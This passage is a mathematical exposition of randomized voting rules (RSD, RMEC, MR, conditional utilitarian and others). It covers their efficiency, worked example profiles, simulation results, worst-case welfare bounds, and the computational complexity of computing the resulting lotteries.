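In *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions*, Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2015) study efficiency when voters' utility functions are uncertain. Later work credits them with showing that whether a lottery is SD-efficient depends only on its support, the set of alternatives to which it gives positive probability. If a lottery is SD-efficient, so is every lottery that gives positive probability only to alternatives in its support.

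To prove this, suppose q is wasteful because q′ is at least as good for every voter and better for some. Going from q to q′ takes weight only from alternatives in q's support. If another lottery p gives weight to all of these alternatives, we can make a scaled-down version of the same change to p. Every voter's running totals then change in the same directions, so p is wasteful too. In the ten-voter example, any lottery with weight on both b and c is therefore wasteful, however small those weights are.

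Averaging efficient outcomes can produce an inefficient lottery. On these ballots, choosing b or c for certain is SD-efficient, but 1/2 b + 1/2 c is worse than 1/2 a + 1/2 d. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022) traces RSD's waste to this effect. Every order of the voters leads to an undominated alternative, but RSD averages over the orders.

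They also use Carroll's theorem that a lottery is SD-efficient exactly when some utility functions fit the ballots and give every alternative in the support the highest total utility. Suppose each of the ten voters, i, gets utility v_i from each alternative she approves and 0 from the others. The total utility of a and d together then exceeds that of b and c together by v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4. This sum is always positive, so b and c can't both have the highest total.

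Waste doesn't require ties. Echenique and colleagues give an example with three strict ballots:

- Voter 1: a, x, b, y, c, z
- Voter 2: b, z, c, x, a, y
- Voter 3: c, y, a, z, b, x

No alternative dominates another. The even lottery over x, y and z gives each voter her second, fourth or sixth choice with equal probability, while the even lottery over a, b and c gives her the first, third or fifth.

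Random dictatorship gives the better of these lotteries, and on strict ballots it is never wasteful. Brandl and colleagues state more generally that a lottery is SD-efficient if every alternative in its support is some voter's only favourite. Any lottery at least as good for all voters would have to give each of these alternatives at least as much probability as the original does. Since the original probabilities already add up to 1, the two lotteries must be the same.

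### Why RMEC is efficient whenever RSD is

Every alternative that has positive probability under RMEC also has positive probability under RSD. To prove this, Aziz and colleagues take an alternative that gets weight from some voter and find an order of the voters in which it remains after the last voter has chosen.

1. Put voter i first. She keeps her top set W, in which x has the best rank vector.
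2. Some other voter has x among her favourites within W. Otherwise, take the remaining voter who puts x highest. She prefers some y in W to x, so y has a higher place on her ballot than x has on any remaining ballot. That would give y the better rank vector.
3. Put the voter found in step 2 next. She keeps only alternatives that she ties with x, so her ballot adds the same amount to all their rank vectors, and x is still the best on the remaining ballots.
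4. Repeat until every voter has a position.

Shrinking a lottery's support can't introduce waste, so RMEC is SD-efficient on every profile where RSD is. As the ten-voter example shows, this result compares when the rules waste probability, not how much they waste.

Step 2 relies on comparing places from the top down, so the proof doesn't cover every equal-contribution rule. Take these ballots:

- Voter 1: {a,b,c}
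- Voter 2: b, a, c
- Voter 3: c, a, b

RSD never chooses *a*, because voter 2 or 3 removes it. RMEC also gives it zero probability. With the scores 3, 2, 1, however, all three alternatives have seven points, so *a* gets a third of voter 1's share.

On approval ballots, RSD gives positive probability to every undominated alternative, since an undominated alternative wins whenever its approvers come first. No ex post efficient rule can give probability to any other alternative. So if any such rule wastes probability on a profile of approval ballots, RSD does too.

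### Four voters with three different lotteries

The converse of the comparison fails, because RMEC can be efficient where RSD isn't:

- Voter 1: {a,c}, b, d
- Voter 2: {a,d}, b, c
- Voter 3: {b,c}, a, d
- Voter 4: {b,d}, a, c

Each alternative is ranked first by two voters. The other two voters rank it second if it is a or b, and third if it is c or d. Under RMEC, voters 1 and 2 therefore give their shares to a, and voters 3 and 4 give theirs to b.

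Under RSD, if voter 1 comes first, she keeps {a,c}. Then a wins if voter 2 or 4 comes next, and c wins if voter 3 does. The three cases where another voter comes first work the same way, so c and d each get probability 1/6.

MR does worst. Each of the four alternatives is in two top sets, so every voter splits her share evenly between her two favourites. The smallest sets then contain one alternative each, and no further round can correct the result.

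| Rule | a | b | c | d | Each voter's last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMEC | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RSD | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| MR | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All three rules give each voter's top set probability 1/2. They differ only in how they divide the other half between her second and last places. RMEC gives second place the most and MR the least, so all four voters prefer RMEC's lottery to RSD's and RSD's to MR's.

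MR does better on a similar profile from *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013), where two of the four voters have a single favourite. RSD gives 5/12 each to a and b and 1/12 each to c and d. MR and RMEC both give 1/2 each to a and b, and every voter prefers this to the RSD lottery.

Aziz also gives a profile on which MR and RSD return the same wasteful lottery:

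- Voter 1: e, a, d, {b,c}
- Voter 2: e, b, c, {a,d}
- Voter 3: {a,c}, {b,d,e}
- Voter 4: {b,d}, {a,c,e}

Both rules give probability 1/2 to e and 1/8 to each of the others. RMEC gives voter 3's share to a and voter 4's to b, because a and b each have one more second-place ranking than their rivals. The resulting lottery, 1/2 e + 1/4 a + 1/4 b, is better for voters 1 and 2 and equally good for voters 3 and 4.

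MR's support also lies inside RSD's, so MR is efficient whenever RSD is. If x survives every round of MR, it also survives RSD when the voters who have x in their top sets go first, followed by those who have x among their favourites of the remaining alternatives, and so on.

### Ballots that leave no room for waste

Aziz, Brandt and Brill show that RSD is always SD-efficient with three or fewer alternatives, which means that RMEC and MR are too. With approval ballots, waste is also impossible when there are four or fewer voters, a result that Aziz and colleagues credit to Duddy in *Fair mixing*. The smallest case in which approval ballots allow waste therefore has five voters and four alternatives.

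These lotteries have also been proved to waste nothing when the alternatives lie on a line and each voter approves an unbroken stretch of it. The alternatives could be meeting times during a day or political parties ordered from left to right. To see why nothing is wasted, we can drop the dominated alternatives, merge exact copies, and number the rest from left to right.

For each k except the last, some voter's approved stretch ends at k, since otherwise k + 1 would dominate k or be a copy of it. If lottery q is at least as good as p for everyone, q gives this stretch at least as much probability as p does. Working along the line from the left, we see that q gives the first k alternatives at least as much probability as p does, for every k. By the same argument from the right, q also gives the last k at least as much. Both can hold only if q and p are the same.

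The ten-voter example doesn't fit on a line because its approved pairs form a ring, from d to c to a to b and back to d.

### How often waste occurs on random ballots

Aziz and colleagues checked every profile with four voters and four alternatives and found that RMEC is SD-efficient on all of them. RSD isn't, as the four-voter example shows.

For larger sizes, they drew profiles at random, with every ranked ballot equally likely. For each combination of four to eight voters and four to eight alternatives, they used 10,000 profiles for RMEC and 1,000 for RSD, which takes much longer to compute. The table adds up their results across the different numbers of alternatives.

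| Voters | RMEC: wasteful profiles out of 50,000 | RSD: wasteful profiles out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 13 |
| 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 8 | 14 | 23 |
| Total | 32 of 250,000 | 63 of 25,000 |

RMEC was wasteful about once in 7,800 profiles and RSD about once in 400. Aziz and colleagues also tested RMEC on the 63 profiles where RSD was wasteful. RMEC was wasteful on only one, which had seven voters and four alternatives.

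These figures show that waste is rare when ballots are independent and uniformly random, and that RMEC then avoids most of RSD's failures. They don't show how much probability the rules waste when they fail. They are also weak evidence about elections where ties follow a pattern, because uniformly random ballots seldom contain the ties needed for waste. About 69% of these ballots have a single favourite, so most of the support probably consists of alternatives that are some voter's only favourite.

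Approval ballots rarely appear in such a sample, since only 255 of the 545,835 possible ballots over eight alternatives have one or two levels. If we count every reordering of voters and renaming of alternatives, the wasteful profile with five approval ballots makes up about one in 1.6 million profiles of its size. RSD passed on all 1,000 random profiles with four voters and four alternatives, though we have seen two profiles of that size on which it fails.

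Ties also follow a pattern when people choose among assignments of houses. Echenique and colleagues report Manea's result that, as the numbers of people and houses in these problems grow, the fraction of profiles on which every ex post efficient lottery is SD-efficient goes to zero. This contrasts with the results from the random samples. Aziz and colleagues leave open how efficient RMEC would be in such problems.

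### The worst cases on approval ballots

In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues measure how much the conditional utilitarian rule and RSD can waste on approval ballots. If some other lottery would multiply every voter's utility by at least t, the rule achieves at most a fraction 1/t of what everyone could have. For the conditional utilitarian rule with n ≥ 5 voters, this fraction never falls below

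$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{3}{n^{1/3}}\left(1-\frac{1}{n^{1/3}}\right),$$

and on some profiles it does fall to the order of n^(−1/3). RSD's fraction can fall to 6 ln(n)/n or lower. With 100 voters, the conditional utilitarian rule therefore guarantees at least 0.52, while RSD guarantees at most 0.28. With 1,000 voters, the figures are 0.27 and about 0.04.

The construction behind the n^(−1/3) rate is easiest to follow with 1,000 voters:

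- 100 voters approve a and 90 each of the alternatives b_1, …, b_900.
- 900 voters each approve their own b_j and ten of the alternatives c_1, …, c_900.

If we spread the approvals evenly, a has 100, each b_j has 11 and each c_j has 10. The first 100 voters give their shares to a. Each of the other 900 gives hers to her own b_j, which has one more approval than any c_j she likes. But ten of b_j's approvals come from voters in the first group, who give it no probability. Voters in the first group get utility 0.19, and the others get 0.001 each.

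If the 900 voters supported the c_j instead, each contribution would help ten of them rather than one. A lottery that puts probability 19/28 on a and spreads the rest evenly over the c_j raises the first group's utility to about 0.68 and the second group's to about 0.0036. Everyone's utility is then about 3.6 times what it was, so the rule achieves at most 0.28 here, close to the guaranteed 0.27. RMEC returns the same lottery as the conditional utilitarian rule on these ballots, so it wastes just as much.

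In the earlier example with 49 core voters and 49 decoy voters, by contrast, the decoy voters already have utility 1. No lottery could therefore raise everyone's utility by a common factor, so the core voters' shortfall is mainly a fairness problem.

RSD does badly when there are a few broadly popular alternatives and very many that only a few voters approve. Suppose 500 voters approve x, the other 500 approve y, and every set of ten voters has an alternative that only those ten approve. The first ten voters in RSD's random order almost always include some from each side. RSD then picks the only alternative all ten approve, which none of the other 990 voters approve. Each voter has about a 0.011 chance of getting an alternative she approves, compared with 0.5 under the conditional utilitarian rule, which returns 1/2 x + 1/2 y.

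This example for RSD needs more than 10^23 alternatives, far more than any election could have, while the one for the conditional utilitarian rule needs 1,801. But the effect also appears in small elections. Aziz and colleagues give an example with six voters and five alternatives, with the same structure as these ballots: {a,d}, {b,d}, {c,d}, {a,e}, {b,e}, {c,e}. RSD gives 1/9 each to a, b and c and 1/3 each to d and e, so every voter has utility 4/9. The conditional utilitarian rule gives 1/2 each to d and e, which raises every voter's utility to 1/2.

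Conversely, on approval ballots, RSD's lottery can't be better for some voters and at least as good for everyone else. Both rules give each voter's share to alternatives she approves, and the conditional utilitarian rule always chooses the ones of these with the most approvals overall. The voters' total utility is therefore at least as high under that rule as under RSD.

### Total welfare in simulations

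The common factor is hard to measure directly, so Aziz and colleagues compared the sum of the voters' utilities with the highest possible sum, which comes from giving all the probability to the most widely approved alternative. If a lottery reaches 90% of that maximum, no other lottery can multiply everyone's utility by more than 1/0.9. The ratio can make a rule look more wasteful than it is, because protecting minorities also lowers the ratio. If nine voters approve only a and one approves only b, the lottery 9/10 a + 1/10 b wastes nothing but reaches only 91% of the maximum.

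The simulations used 100 random approval profiles for each size. With ten voters and between three and 20 alternatives, the conditional utilitarian rule averaged 0.92 to 0.965 of the maximum, and RSD averaged 0.88 to 0.90. With three voters, RSD's averages are sometimes higher than the conditional utilitarian rule's, which is impossible if both rules are run on the same profiles. The draws must have differed between the rules, so a gap of a percentage point or two means little.

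In *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*, Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020) separate the loss that fairness requires from the loss due to a particular rule. They prove that no rule satisfying fair share can guarantee more than 2/√m of the maximum total, where m is the number of alternatives. The conditional utilitarian rule guarantees at least 2/√m − 2/m, which is nearly the best possible. In their hard case, k voters approve one common alternative and k² others each approve a different one. With k = 10, fair share limits the total to 18% of the maximum, even though the resulting lottery is SD-efficient.

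They also simulated elections with up to 1,000 voters under three models of how people vote. In the independent model, each voter approves alternatives at random. In the Mallows model, voters' rankings are noisy copies of one of three reference rankings, and each voter approves some number from the top of hers. In the spatial model, voters and projects are random points in a square, and each voter approves the projects nearest to her. The averages for 1,000 voters and ten alternatives, as fractions of the maximum total, are:

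| Rule | Independent | Mallows | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Nash product | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Even split over approved alternatives | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Egalitarian | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Michorzewski and colleagues write that the conditional utilitarian rule averages at least 96% in all three models, but their figures for the spatial model are 92% with 10 alternatives and 93% with 50. The lowest value in that model was 70%.

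The rules perform almost equally well in the independent model. When 1,000 people approve alternatives at random, all the alternatives get similar support, so almost any lottery does well. When opinions have some structure, the conditional utilitarian rule scores well above the even split, with 0.92 against 0.76 in the spatial model.

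## How computing time grows with voters and alternatives

In the simulations for *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues left RSD out of the elections with 15 and 20 voters because computing its lotteries became very slow. Fifteen voters can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways. The conditional utilitarian rule, which they call the easiest of their rules to compute, posed no difficulty at these sizes.

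We can compare rules by counting simple steps, such as reading one entry on a ballot or comparing two numbers. A desktop computer carries out very roughly a billion of these per second. The notation O(m²n) means the number of steps is at most some constant times m²n.

### Sorting the rank vectors once

Aziz and colleagues state that RMEC takes O(m²n) time. The bound follows from the algorithm:

1. Reading the ballots and counting the places takes about mn steps.
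2. A voter may have up to m favourites. Finding the best takes up to m − 1 comparisons of rank vectors, and each comparison may go through all m entries. This is about m² steps for one voter.
3. With n voters, it is m²n steps. Splitting the shares adds at most mn more.

This way of organising the work repeats many comparisons, because different voters compare the same rank vectors. It is quicker to sort the m vectors once, which takes about m log m comparisons of up to m entries each. We then number the alternatives from best to worst, giving the same number to those with equal vectors. Each voter only has to find the lowest number in her top set, which takes at most m steps. The total is

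$$O(mn + m^2\log m).$$

With 1,000 voters and 100 alternatives, m²n is 10 million, while mn + m² log m is about 170,000 (with base-2 logarithms). Of those 170,000 steps, 100,000 are for reading the ballots, which every program must do in full because any unread entry might change a rank vector. With a million voters, the total is about 100 million steps, nearly all of them for reading ballots.

Evenly spaced scores reduce the total computing time slightly further, to O(mn), because each alternative then has a single number instead of a vector.

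None of this requires rounding. With ten alternatives, a voter splits her share among at most ten of them, and every whole number from 1 to 10 divides 2,520. A program can therefore count in units of 1/(2,520n) and use only whole numbers. With 100 alternatives, a 41-digit number replaces 2,520, and a computer can still handle it easily.

### The cost of further rounds

MR takes longer because it repeats its split inside smaller and smaller sets. Aziz notes that there are at most m levels, with at most m sets on each, and that processing one set takes O(m³n) time. The total is therefore O(m⁵n), or 10 trillion steps for 1,000 voters and 100 alternatives.

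The actual number of steps is much lower, because the sets on one level don't overlap and so can't all be large. The slowest part of processing a set of size s is finding the smallest intersections, which takes about s²n steps because every pair of alternatives in the set must be compared on every ballot. The sizes of the sets on one level add up to at most m, so a whole level takes at most about m²n steps, and all the levels together take at most about m³n. In the same example, this is a billion steps instead of 10 trillion.

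### Counting the orders in which an alternative wins

Running RSD once takes about mn steps. The exact lottery is also easy to compute if every voter has a single favourite, but it becomes difficult when voters tie alternatives at the top.

An alternative's probability under RSD is the number of voter orders in which it wins, divided by n!. (If some alternatives are exact copies, we can merge them first and divide their joint probability equally afterwards.) Computing this probability therefore amounts to counting those orders, which is a problem in #P, the counting version of NP. An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, when proposed solutions can be checked quickly, and the corresponding #P problem is to count the solutions. Here a solution is an order in which the alternative wins, and we check it by running RSD in that order.

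A problem is #P-complete if it is in #P and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Counting solutions reveals whether any exist, so a fast algorithm for a #P-complete problem would imply P = NP.

In *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship*, Aziz and colleagues prove that computing an RSD probability is #P-complete, even on approval ballots.

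### How an election can count set covers

Their proof starts from a problem known to be #P-complete. Given a set U and q of its subsets, S_1, …, S_q, a cover is a selection of these subsets that together contain every element of U. The problem is to count the covers of each size.

To turn this into an election, we make every element of U an alternative and add one more, a. There are two kinds of voters:

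- For each subset S_i, one set voter approves everything except the elements of S_i.
- A further k opponents approve everything except a.

When a set voter chooses before any opponent, she removes the remaining elements of S_i. If the set voters who come before the first opponent form a cover, only a is left and it wins. Otherwise, the first opponent still has an element of U to choose, so she removes a.

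Let x_j be the number of covers of size j. The voters in such a cover can come first in j! orders, any of the k opponents can follow them, and the remaining voters can come in any order. The number of orders in which a wins is therefore

$$\sum_{j=1}^{q} j!\; k\; (q+k-j-1)!\; x_j.$$

For example, let U = {x,y,z} and let the subsets be {x,y}, {y,z} and {z}. With one opponent, the ballots are:

- Voter 1: {a,z}
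- Voter 2: {a,x}
- Voter 3: {a,x,y}
- Voter 4: {x,y,z}

No single subset covers U. The first subset and either of the others together cover it, as do all three, so x_1 = 0, x_2 = 2 and x_3 = 1. The formula gives 4 + 6 = 10 winning orders out of 24, so a has probability 5/12.

Now suppose that we don't know the numbers of covers but have a fast program for RSD. We run it with one, two and three opponents, and it returns 5/12, 7/30 and 3/20 for a. Multiplying each by the number of orders and cancelling common factors leaves three equations:

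$$x_1+x_2+3x_3=5,\qquad 3x_1+2x_2+3x_3=7,\qquad 2x_1+x_2+x_3=3.$$

The only solution to these equations is (0, 2, 1). With q subsets, we use q elections and get q equations. Aziz and colleagues show that these equations always have a unique solution, using a known fact about a matrix related to Pascal's triangle. A fast program for RSD would therefore let us count set covers quickly.

Deciding whether an RSD probability reaches a given threshold is also hard, because a fast way to do it would let us compute the exact probability fast. Every RSD probability is a whole number divided by n!, so we could find it with about n log n threshold questions, each halving the range of possible values.

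### Testing for any chance at all

It is easy, by contrast, to find out whether an alternative has any chance of winning under RSD. To test a, Aziz and colleagues build an order one voter at a time:

1. Look for a remaining voter who has a among her favourites of the alternatives still left.
2. If there is none, a has probability zero.
3. Otherwise, put her next in the order, keep only her favourites, and repeat.
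4. If every voter gets a position, a has a positive probability.

No choice in step 1 can lead to a dead end. Suppose a wins in some order, and a voter who could accept a if she went now comes later in that order. Moving her forward removes only alternatives other than a. Every voter after her who kept a from the larger set would still keep it from the smaller one, so a still wins. We can therefore rearrange any winning order, step by step, into the order that the test builds.

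In the set-cover election, the test puts all the set voters first and checks whether they remove all of U. This shows immediately whether a cover exists, but not how many covers there are.

### Few voters or few alternatives

There are faster ways to compute RSD than checking all n! orders. *Parametrized Algorithms for Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz and Mestre, 2014) groups the voters by their view of one alternative a. A voter's signature consists of the alternatives she likes better than a and those she ties with a. How she orders the alternatives below a doesn't matter, since they can't lead her to eliminate a.

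Once one voter with a given signature has chosen and kept a, the others with that signature have no further effect on whether a wins. We therefore only need to know which signatures have already appeared. Suppose the signatures in a set X have not, t(X) voters have one of these signatures, and t_i of them have signature i. The number M(X) of orders of these voters in which a survives is

$$M(X)=\sum_i t_i!\binom{t(X)-1}{t_i-1}\,M(X\setminus\{i\}).$$

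The sum includes only the signatures in X whose voters would keep alternative a at this step. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to place the other t_i − 1 voters with signature i, and t_i! counts the ways to arrange all t_i of them. With s signatures, there are 2^s possible sets X, so the algorithm takes O(mn + ms·2^s) time for each alternative.

The number of signatures is at most the number of different ballots, which is at most n. With 15 voters and 20 alternatives, the second term is at most about 10 million, far less than the 1.3 trillion orders. The computation is also manageable for a large electorate if voters submit few different ballots. With 1,000 voters, five alternatives and ten signatures, it takes about 56,000 steps per alternative.

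Aziz and Mestre also give a bound of O(mn + m·3^m·2^(3^m)) for elections with few alternatives, using the fact that m alternatives allow at most 3^m signatures. With only four alternatives, this bound exceeds 10^26.

We can do much better by keeping track of the remaining alternatives instead. Let B be the set still left, and let N(B) be the voters who are not indifferent among all of B. Anyone who has already chosen is indifferent among everything left, so the voters in N(B) have all yet to choose. The random order makes each of them equally likely to be the next to narrow B. If L(B) is the RSD lottery starting from B, and T_i(B) is voter i's set of favourites within B, then

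$$L(B)=\frac{1}{|N(B)|}\sum_{i\in N(B)}L(T_i(B)).$$

If N(B) is empty, L(B) divides the probability equally over B.

In the set-cover example, if voter 1 comes first, she leaves {a,z}. Voters 2 and 3 would then choose a and voter 4 would choose z, so a wins with probability 2/3. The probability is 1/2 if voter 2 comes first, 1/2 if voter 3 does and 0 if voter 4 does. The average is 5/12, which matches the result from counting orders.

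This method considers at most 2^m sets and takes about mn steps for each. With ten alternatives and 1,000 voters, it takes about 10 million steps, which a computer can do in well under a second. With 20 alternatives it takes about 20 billion steps, and with 100 it takes about 10^35. So a city choosing among ten projects can compute RSD's lottery even if thousands of residents vote, but a city that receives 100 proposals may not be able to.

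### Estimating the lottery by repeated draws

When the exact lottery is out of reach, we can run RSD many times and record how often each alternative wins. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, bounds the chance that an observed frequency after k draws differs from the true probability by at least ε. The bound is 2e^(−2kε²). Adding it up over m alternatives shows that all the estimates are accurate to within ε, except with probability at most δ, if

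$$k\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ten alternatives, an error of 0.01 and 99% confidence, this gives about 38,000 draws. The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of voters, although each draw takes longer with more voters. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 100 times as many draws.

Picking a single winner doesn't require estimating the probabilities, because one draw already selects each alternative with exactly the right probability. A radio station can also use RSD without computing the probabilities, by making a new draw for every song. Over time, each genre's share of airtime approaches its RSD probability, but playing 38,000 songs of three and a half minutes each takes about three months.

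A city usually divides its budget only once. If the budget is 10 million euros, an error of 0.01 is 100,000 euros, which could be the whole cost of a small project. A second set of draws would also give a different division, and residents could reasonably ask why the city used the first. Aziz and Mestre therefore consider the exact probabilities crucial when the probabilities represent shares of time or resources.

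The city could announce the random draws in advance and treat their average as the official result. Anyone could then repeat the calculation, but voters would not have equal influence. With 1,000 voters and 38,000 draws, each voter comes first 38 times on average, but some would probably come first about 20 times and others nearly 60. The city could correct this by putting every voter first in the same number of draws. Each voter would then be certain of her 1/n share, though the later positions would still be random.

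### Why small probabilities are hard to estimate

An estimate with an error of 0.01 is useless for an alternative whose probability is much smaller. Suppose we apply the set-cover construction to ten elements, with a separate subset for each, and add 90 opponents. Alternative a wins only if all ten set voters come before all the opponents, which has a probability of about 6 × 10^−14. In any realistic number of draws, a would almost certainly never win, so its estimated probability would be zero.

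A fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS) would solve this problem. *Probabilistic Inference of Winners in Elections by Independent Random Voters* (2021) defines it as a randomised algorithm whose estimate has a relative error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time must be polynomial in the input size, 1/ε and log(1/δ). With ε = 0.01, it would have to estimate even a probability of 10^−14 to within 1% of its value.

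In their 2017 papers on RMEC and on fair mixing, Aziz and colleagues say it is an open question whether RSD has an FPRAS. No one seems to have published an answer since. However, the set-cover election is enough to show that RSD has no FPRAS unless NP = RP. RP is a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve, and most researchers doubt that it equals NP.

The argument compares two cases, with q subsets and k = q⁴ opponents:

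1. Suppose some c subsets cover U. Then a wins whenever the corresponding c voters all come before the opponents. This has probability c!k!/(c + k)!, which is at least 1/(2k)^c.
2. Suppose instead that every cover needs at least 2c subsets. Then a can win only if at least 2c set voters come before all the opponents. Adding up the probabilities for all groups of 2c set voters gives at most (q/k)^(2c).
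3. Dividing the first bound by the second gives (k/(2q²))^c. Since k = q⁴, a's probability in the first case is at least (q²/2)^c times its probability in the second.

With ten subsets, the probabilities differ by a factor of at least 50, so an estimate with small relative error would distinguish the two cases. *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* reports that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a cover within a certain factor of the minimum size, and this factor exceeds 2 if the subsets can be large enough. The proofs of such results show that distinguishing the two cases is itself NP-hard. An FPRAS for RSD would therefore solve NP-hard problems with high probability, which implies NP = RP.

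Conversely, if NP = RP, then every problem in #P has an FPRAS, as *Relating counting complexity to non-uniform probability measures* (2017) explains. RSD's counting problem is in #P, so RSD has an FPRAS if and only if NP = RP.

Quantities that can't be very small are easier to estimate. A voter's top set has a probability of at least 1/n under RSD, so a number of draws proportional to n/ε² is enough to estimate it with relative error ε at any fixed level of confidence. Caragiannis and Homrighausen (2024), in *Estimating the Expected Social Welfare and Cost of Random Serial Dictatorship*, prove a similar result for assigning n items to n people. They estimate the total value that people can expect from their items, and show that a number of draws proportional to

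$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

is both sufficient and necessary. The reason is much the same. Each person gets her favourite item with probability at least 1/n, so RSD's expected total is at least 1/n of the best possible total.

### Rules that need an optimiser

Maximal lotteries, the egalitarian rule and the Nash product rule each require solving an optimisation problem. They take more work to program than RMEC, but standard software can solve these problems.

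*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) describes a game in which two players each choose an alternative. The payoff is the majority margin of one player's alternative over the other's. A maximal lottery is an optimal random strategy in this game. It can be computed by linear programming, a method for finding numbers that satisfy linear inequalities, often while maximising a linear quantity.

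In the earlier example with seven voters, three submit a, b, c, two submit b, c, a, and two submit c, a, b. Alternative a beats b by 3 votes, b beats c by 3, and c beats a by 1. A maximal lottery must not lose on average to any of the three alternatives. Writing a, b and c for the probabilities, this requires

$$c\ge 3b,\qquad a\ge c,\qquad 3b\ge a.$$

These inequalities can all hold only if a = c = 3b, so the lottery is 3/7 a + 1/7 b + 3/7 c. With m alternatives and n voters, computing the margins takes about m²n steps, and the linear program has m variables. Aziz notes that computing strict maximal lotteries, the maximal lotteries with the largest possible support, is at least as hard as linear programming in general.

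The egalitarian rule for approval ballots first maximises the lowest utility, then fixes the utilities of the voters who can't get more, and repeats this for the rest. Aziz and colleagues report in *Fair mixing* that the rule takes at most n + 1 linear programs with m variables each. The worst case is unlikely in practice, because one program often fixes many voters' utilities at once, and voters with identical ballots count as one.

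*Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (2020) notes that the Nash product rule leads to a convex program. Solvers find only an approximate solution, which is unavoidable if the exact probabilities are irrational. We can estimate the computing time from the repeated redistribution process described earlier, in which each adjustment takes about mn steps. Starting from the uniform lottery, t adjustments bring the average logarithm of the voters' utilities to within ln(m)/t of its maximum. With 100 alternatives, about 460 adjustments therefore bring the geometric mean of the utilities to within 1% of its maximum.

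The table gives rough numbers of steps for 1,000 voters. The figures for the linear programs are based on an assumed 30 solver iterations, each taking m² steps per constraint. The figures for the maximum payment rule apply to a program that updates its counts of supporters as voters pay.

| Rule | Ballots | Growth in n and m | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMEC | ranked | mn + m² log m | 10,000 | 170,000 |
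| MR | ranked | m³n | 1 million | 1 billion |
| RSD, one draw | ranked | mn | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| RSD, estimated to within 0.01 | ranked | mn log m | 380 million | 5 billion |
| RSD, exact | ranked | 2^m mn | 10 million | 10^35 |
| Maximal lotteries | ranked | m²n and one linear program | 130,000 | 40 million |
| Conditional utilitarian | approval | mn | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Maximum payment | approval | mn + m² | 10,000 | 110,000 |
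| Nash product, to within 1% | approval | mn log m | 2 million | 50 million |
| Egalitarian | approval | up to n + 1 linear programs | 3 billion | 300 billion |

With ten alternatives, even the slowest entry takes only seconds, so computing time is a poor reason to prefer one of these rules over another. With 100 alternatives, only exact RSD is impractical to compute on arbitrary ballots. RMEC's more practical advantage may be that people can check it. A voter can see where her share went by finding the alternatives in her top set that place highest in the published ranking.

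### When the alternatives are too many to list

All these figures assume that someone can list the alternatives. This isn't possible when people vote on ways to assign houses, since there are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to assign 20 houses to 20 people. In that case RSD is the easiest rule to run, because each person takes her favourite remaining house when her turn comes.

Its probabilities are still hard to compute. Aziz and colleagues prove that finding the probability that a given person gets a given house is #P-complete. Aziz and Mestre show that, under standard assumptions, even a randomised algorithm can't approximate these probabilities efficiently. One obstacle is that an estimate with small relative error is zero exactly when the true probability is, so it would reveal whether that probability is positive, which is NP-complete to decide. In elections with a list of alternatives, the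 test for a positive probability removes this obstacle.

RMEC would need a new algorithm here. It splits a person's share equally among all the assignments in her top set that tie for the best rank vector, and there may be an enormous number of them. Methods for rank-maximal matchings can find one of these assignments without listing them all, but RMEC's lottery depends on the whole set.
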